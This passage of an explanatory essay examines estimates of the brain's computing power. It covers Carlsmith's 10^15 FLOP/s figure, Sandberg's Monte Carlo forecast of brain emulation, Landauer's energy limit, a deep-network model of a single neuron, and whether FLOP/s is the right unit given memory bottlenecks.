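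They explain that estimates near 10^15 assume most of the brain's computing happens at synapses, and that the true figure could be much higher if smaller structures matter, or lower if a program can treat groups of neurons as units. They also give a high estimate of 10^21, based on the same neuron network that Carlsmith discusses, which needs about 10 million operations to simulate each millisecond of one neuron. They expected a single supercomputer to reach 10^21 in the late 2030s if the growth of the previous 15 years continued. Their viewers therefore get a range, but are also wrongly told that earlier researchers had roughly agreed on 10^15.

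Two works from 2026 use single figures more openly. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 FLOP/s as a conventional unit, and none of its claims depend on whether real brains match it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by contrast, divides the world's computing power by Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s.

Using only the median in such a division distorts the result even if the median is right. Under the simple distribution described above, with three independent inputs, the expected number of minds is about 3.3 times the number calculated from 10^15, because low requirements raise the average number of minds more than high requirements lower it. The expected requirement is also about 3.3 times 10^15, because high values raise that average more than low values lower it. Both gaps widen if the distribution has longer tails, and Carlsmith's stated probabilities have a longer upper tail.

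### A forecast that kept the spread

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, shows that a forecaster can do without a central value for brain compute. He wanted to estimate when whole brain emulation might arrive, but how much detail it needs was unsettled, so his program generated 100,000 possible futures and chose the level of detail at random in each. The choices centred around detailed electrophysiology, following the consensus of the 2007 workshop, with a variance of one level. The program then looked up the processing requirement for the chosen level.

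Even one level makes a large difference to the computing power required. If the centre were exactly level 5, about two-thirds of the draws would lie between level 4, which the level table lists at 10^18 FLOP/s, and level 6, which it lists at 10^25. A project's computing budget also varied, from $1 million to $1 billion, and each future had its own curve for the price of computing, which eventually levelled off. Emulation arrived once hardware, brain scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

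Among the futures that reached emulation, the median date was 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent reached it before 2040. In 20 percent of all futures, computers never became powerful enough. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, the median date moved five years earlier, to 2059, but the share of futures in which computers never became powerful enough rose to 51 percent. The median date alone would therefore make emulation look more likely under the second set of prices.

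If the same model used 10^15 FLOP/s, emulation would have to wait only for scanning and neuroscience. Ten V100 processors provide that much arithmetic and cost about $100,000 in 2020, a tenth of the smallest budget in the model. In Sandberg's futures, hardware was the last to arrive 56 percent of the time. At 10^22 FLOP/s, the level table's figure for electrophysiology, enough V100s would cost about a trillion dollars, a thousand times the largest budget.

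Sandberg's distribution is only as reliable as its inputs, which he calls his own guesses, and the level table behind them contains errors. The distribution also concerns emulation rather than task performance, so his higher compute requirements don't show that Carlsmith's 10^15 is too low. But readers can see how the date changes with the level of detail, and can replace the guesses with better ones.

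## Whether outside evidence supports the narrowed range

The working range of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s rests mostly on counts of spikes through synapses. It can also be checked against the energy needed to erase information, models of single neurons, and the computing that AI systems use. The energy limit makes the highest published figures hard to defend. None of these checks singles out 10^15, and one neuron model, scaled up to the whole brain, gives a figure a million times higher.

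### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that erasing a bit of information can take. A memory cell that holds either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The laws of physics don't let two different states of the world merge into one, so the difference has to pass into the surroundings as heat. At absolute temperature T, the heat is at least

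E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, which gives Carlsmith's limit of about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second on the brain's 20 watts.

Sandberg's limit in *Energetics of the brain and AI* is higher, 1.6 × 10^22, because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. He gives the same formula as above, but it doesn't produce that value. He probably used a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one, which would produce it. The correct limit is lower by a factor of about 2.4.

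He divided the limit among 100 billion neurons with about 8,000 synapses each and got 20 million bit erasures per synapse per second, 17 times the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed to simulate one Hodgkin–Huxley compartment. The correction lowers these figures to about 8 million erasures and 7 times. A computer that simulated one such compartment per synapse and erased one 8-bit number per FLOP would therefore need more than 20 watts at body temperature, even if it were perfectly efficient.

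The next table gives the least power that several published figures would require if each operation erased one bit.

| Operations per second | Source | Least power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central value | 3 microwatts |
| 10^21 | The level Carlsmith thinks is very probably enough | 3 watts |
| 10^23 | Thagard, as printed; De Castro | 300 watts |
| 10^26 | Thagard, with his arithmetic corrected | 300 kilowatts |
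| 10^28 | Tuszynski | 30 megawatts |

The estimates in the last three rows are impossible for a brain that runs on 20 watts, but only if the operations are irreversible, meaning that their inputs can't be worked out from their outputs. Tuszynski's proteins could change state 10^28 times a second if heat alone flipped them, since random flips use no net energy, but random flips don't compute anything. The quantum computing that he and Woolf propose for microtubules could in principle avoid the limit, because quantum operations are reversible until something measures or disturbs them. Sandberg points out that correcting errors in such a system also takes energy.

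### Why a FLOP is not an erasure

An 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits. Real processors use far more energy than that erasure requires. A Titan X, a graphics processor from the time of Sandberg's paper, ran at 6.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 250 watts, or about 4 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP. That is enough energy to erase more than ten billion bits at Landauer's limit.

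The conversion can also fail in the other direction, because a physical process may erase very little information and still take an enormous number of FLOP to model. Carlsmith notes that a system that uses hardly any energy can need a great deal of computing to model in detail. The roadmap's 10^43 FLOP/s is an estimate of the computing needed to model single molecules, so the brain's power supply doesn't rule it out.

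To derive a limit on FLOP/s from Landauer's principle, one must also assume that a computer can do the useful part of the brain's processing without using many more FLOP than the number of bits the brain erases. Carlsmith finds arguments of this general kind persuasive, though not airtight, and some of them don't rely directly on the principle. Several of the experts he consulted were quite confident in them, but others weren't.

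The limit doesn't help to choose among figures below about 10^21. The energy that real signals use is more informative. *Energetics of the brain and AI* cites a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who assigned 10^-10 joules to each spike and 10^-14 joules to each synaptic transmission. At 10^11 spikes and 10^15 transmissions a second, each kind of event uses 10 watts, which adds up to the brain's 20 watts. Counting molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, gives the same energies per event.

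If these energies are right, the brain doesn't have enough energy for many more than 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. The real number is probably lower, because Meier's budget includes no energy for maintaining the neurons' resting voltage. This limit supports the low firing rates in recent estimates, although Lennie's figures also start from the energy supply. It doesn't help determine how many FLOP to count for each spike.

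Sandberg also considers how much information the brain loses as it runs. If a brain's state is known to a fixed precision, small differences grow, and one bit is lost each time the set of possible states doubles. In a simple model neuron, Monteforte and Wolf found a loss of about one bit per spike, which gives 10^11 bits a second for the whole brain if each neuron spikes once a second. That is almost eleven orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit, and Sandberg calls it a "very weak" bound on the energy a brain-like machine would need.

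### A deep network for one neuron

Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike assumes that a fairly simple model can capture how a neuron processes its inputs. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, argues that neurons are much more complex than that. He, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict when a neuron would fire.

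The cell was a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. The team gave it random input spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time. For every millisecond, a network received the recent spikes at each synapse and had to predict the cell's voltage and whether it would fire.

The first network to succeed had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it would rank the one with the spike higher 99.1 percent of the time. It also accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. Other networks with five to eight layers did about as well.

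A network with only one hidden unit was enough to match an integrate-and-fire neuron. Matching the rat neuron took only one hidden layer of 128 units once the team removed its NMDA receptors. These synaptic channels respond to the local voltage, so the effect of one input depends on which nearby inputs have just been active. Beniaguev attributes most of the depth needed to match the intact neuron to the way these receptors interact with the shape of the dendrites.

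The scaled-up figure of 10^21 FLOP/s is based on this network and uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^10 FLOP/s for each neuron. The simulated cell received input equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses at one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses at four, or 16,000 spikes a second in total. The network therefore uses about 600,000 FLOP per spike, 6,000 times Carlsmith's upper figure for estimates based on synapse counts.

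### Why the network's cost may not be the neuron's

Using this network for every neuron in the brain probably overstates the total, even if the network is right for the rat cell. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and a review that Carlsmith cites puts only about 10 to 20 billion in the cortex. If only cortical neurons needed such a network, they would take 1 to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the other cells would add to that.

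A more basic reply is that needing a lot of computation to imitate a neuron doesn't show that the neuron itself does a lot of computation. Beniaguev and his co-authors call the size of their network an upper bound, because they tried only two types of network and their training might have missed a smaller one that works as well. They think the bound may be fairly close to the true minimum, since the same method found a tiny network for the integrate-and-fire neuron. But success with a simple cell doesn't show that training will find the smallest network for a complicated one.

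The results also show how much the compute needed to simulate a cell depends on the choice of model. The network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it imitated, partly because it used specialised hardware. Both reproduce the same cell, so neither model's compute requirement can be a property of the cell.

The brain's tasks may not require such accurate predictions either. Carlsmith guesses that in many contexts, though not all, it is enough to know how often a neuron fires. One reason comes from a simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman, in which changing a single spike among millions reorganised the whole pattern of firing within half a second. Real brains keep working even though noise constantly shifts their spikes, so their abilities probably don't depend on the exact timing of most spikes.

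Simpler models can also predict neural activity accurately. Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a different simulated cortical neuron with more than 90 percent accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying one nonlinear function. Song and colleagues used recorded input spikes to predict spikes in a rat's hippocampus during a memory task with about 95 percent accuracy. These results use different cells and measures, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, and Carlsmith didn't estimate the FLOP/s that either model needs. But they make it plausible that much of the seven-layer network's computation adds precision that the brain doesn't use.

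The percentages are weaker evidence about real neurons than they appear to be, because the seven-layer network imitates a simulation and nobody knows how faithful that simulation is. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that researchers have no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns a specific pattern of synaptic inputs into spikes. They can't record from all of a cell's synapses at once or stimulate them all in arbitrary patterns. A real neuron could therefore need a larger or smaller network than the simulated one does.

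Beniaguev himself cites evidence that could lower a synapse count. According to a 2015 study, about 90 percent of the excitatory synapses on a neuron have a nearly negligible effect on the voltage at the cell body. A program that could ignore them would have to process only a tenth as many spikes. He suggests that learning may later strengthen these weak synapses, in which case a model that learns would still have to track them.

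### Dettmers's estimate and the lack of consensus

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers reached almost the same total in 2015, estimating the brain's compute at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is nearly two million times the practical speed he gave for the fastest computer of July 2013. Carlsmith says the estimate covers possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. It appears in a section on the cerebellum's inputs and outputs in Dettmers's article. Nobody knows enough about what dendrites compute to justify four significant digits.

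The agreement between Dettmers's estimate and the scaled-up network is weak evidence for 10^21, because both assume that the brain's abilities depend on a lot of computation inside each neuron. Landauer's principle also gives a limit of about 10^21 8-bit FLOPs, but this is a coincidence, because the limit depends only on the brain's power and temperature, so it would be the same even if dendrites computed nothing.

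Newer calculations fall in between. Schons's figure of about 10^19 FLOP/s, from the work on the 2025 brain emulation report, is a thousand times the top of the working range, but it is an estimate of the compute needed for emulation.

Carlsmith qualifies his conclusion by writing that "there's no consensus in neuroscience (or elsewhere)." The experts he interviewed disagreed about basic parts of the calculation. Barak Pearlmutter thought the computing needed to decide when neurons fire would be negligible compared with the computing needed at synapses. Blake Richards thought it reasonable to allow about ten times as much computing for learning as for a spike's immediate effect. Konrad Kording preferred to estimate the computing needed for learning from changes in ion channels, which could make the estimate much higher. Eric Jonas had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information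 a neuron can store.

Better recordings might not settle these disagreements. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns in the data but couldn't work out how the chip organises its processing. Carlsmith nevertheless warns against treating ignorance as evidence for a high figure, since being unable to rule out a requirement doesn't make it the best guess.

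### What AI systems can show

An AI system that performs a task gives direct evidence of how much computing is enough for that task. Language models now write software from a description, which is one of Carlsmith's examples of what a brain can do. Anyone who knows a model's size can estimate its running cost. Such a model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition with every weight it uses:

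FLOP per token ≈ 2 × number of weights in use

Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses 10^11 weights. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, ignoring the extra computation that long texts require. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is enough for 18 million tokens. If the model can finish an hour's programming task within those 18 million tokens, including any failed attempts and parallel copies, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the task.

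This calculation needs the number of active weights and the number of tokens used. Outsiders can only guess these numbers when a model's developer keeps them private. Drexler's comparisons had firmer inputs because they used published compute figures, but they covered much narrower systems.

Even an exact measure of the computing a machine uses for a task would show only that this amount is enough, not how much the brain uses. Sandberg's example is adding a list of a thousand numbers, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. Dividing the thousand additions by an hour would imply that the brain runs at about 0.3 FLOP/s. The example is extreme, but a language model might also do some parts of programming in a way that suits a computer much better than a brain.

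Very high estimates become harder to believe when a small machine can do a task that brains are good at. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg calculated that this implies 4 × 10^20 operations per second, or up to 10^22 with more efficient processors. He replied that a graphics processor could already transcribe speech fairly well, and that this task is "hardly 10^-11 of a brain", which would be about one neuron out of 100 billion. His reply is persuasive against 10^22, but it can't help choose between 10^14 and 10^16, because nobody knows the true fraction to within a factor of a hundred.

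Failures are even less informative, because a model that can't do something people can do may lack the right training rather than enough FLOP/s. The compute needed to run a finished model also leaves out learning, which a brain does with the same 20 watts it uses for everything else and which Carlsmith includes in his budget. Schons explains that language models are not simulations of brains, any more than an aeroplane is a simulation of a bird. The compute needed to run them is therefore no evidence of how much emulating a brain would take.

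### Whether FLOP/s is the right unit

All of these comparisons assume that arithmetic limits a machine. Schons argues that the main limit for brain models today is how quickly a computer can read and write data. His example of a near-complete human simulation is a 2024 project at Fudan University, which ran 86 billion simulated neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The neurons averaged only 600 synapses each, and the program took two hours to simulate each minute of activity.

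Running the Fudan program in real time would have taken about 1.7 million of the processors it used, even if the work divided perfectly among them. Counting the model's arithmetic suggests a far smaller requirement. Its roughly 5 × 10^13 synapses need 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s at one spike a second and one FLOP per spike. By Izhikevich's figures, updating 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons every millisecond adds at most around 10^15 FLOP/s. Ten V100s have that nominal capacity. Some of the gap may be extra arithmetic in the program, but the comparison shows how little one can learn from a FLOP/s figure about the machine someone would have to build.

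Schons estimates that the simplest human-scale model needs 20,000 graphics processors and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory, or 50 to 150 gigabytes per processor. If the program updated everything 10,000 times a second, each processor would have to read 500 to 1,500 terabytes of data a second. The memory of current processors can't deliver data nearly that fast, so they would spend most of their time waiting for it.

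Carlsmith accepts that memory and communication matter as much as FLOP/s, and calls his focus on FLOP/s a key limitation. He chose the unit mainly because Cotra's forecast needed it. He argues that a machine with enough memory and fast enough connections still has to do the arithmetic, so it makes sense to ask how much it must do. He also acknowledges that a computer's design can add overhead, since the brain keeps memory and processing in the same place while most computers move data between them.

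This answer works for the question he asked, but not for dividing the world's computing power by 10^15 to find how many minds it could run, because that division assumes that every processor can use its full rate. The amount of arithmetic needed also depends on how much memory a machine has, since a program can store results instead of recalculating them. At the extreme, a giant look-up table could hold the right response to every possible input and would need almost no FLOP/s. Carlsmith excludes such unrealistic amounts of memory, but more modest trades between memory and arithmetic could still change the figure.
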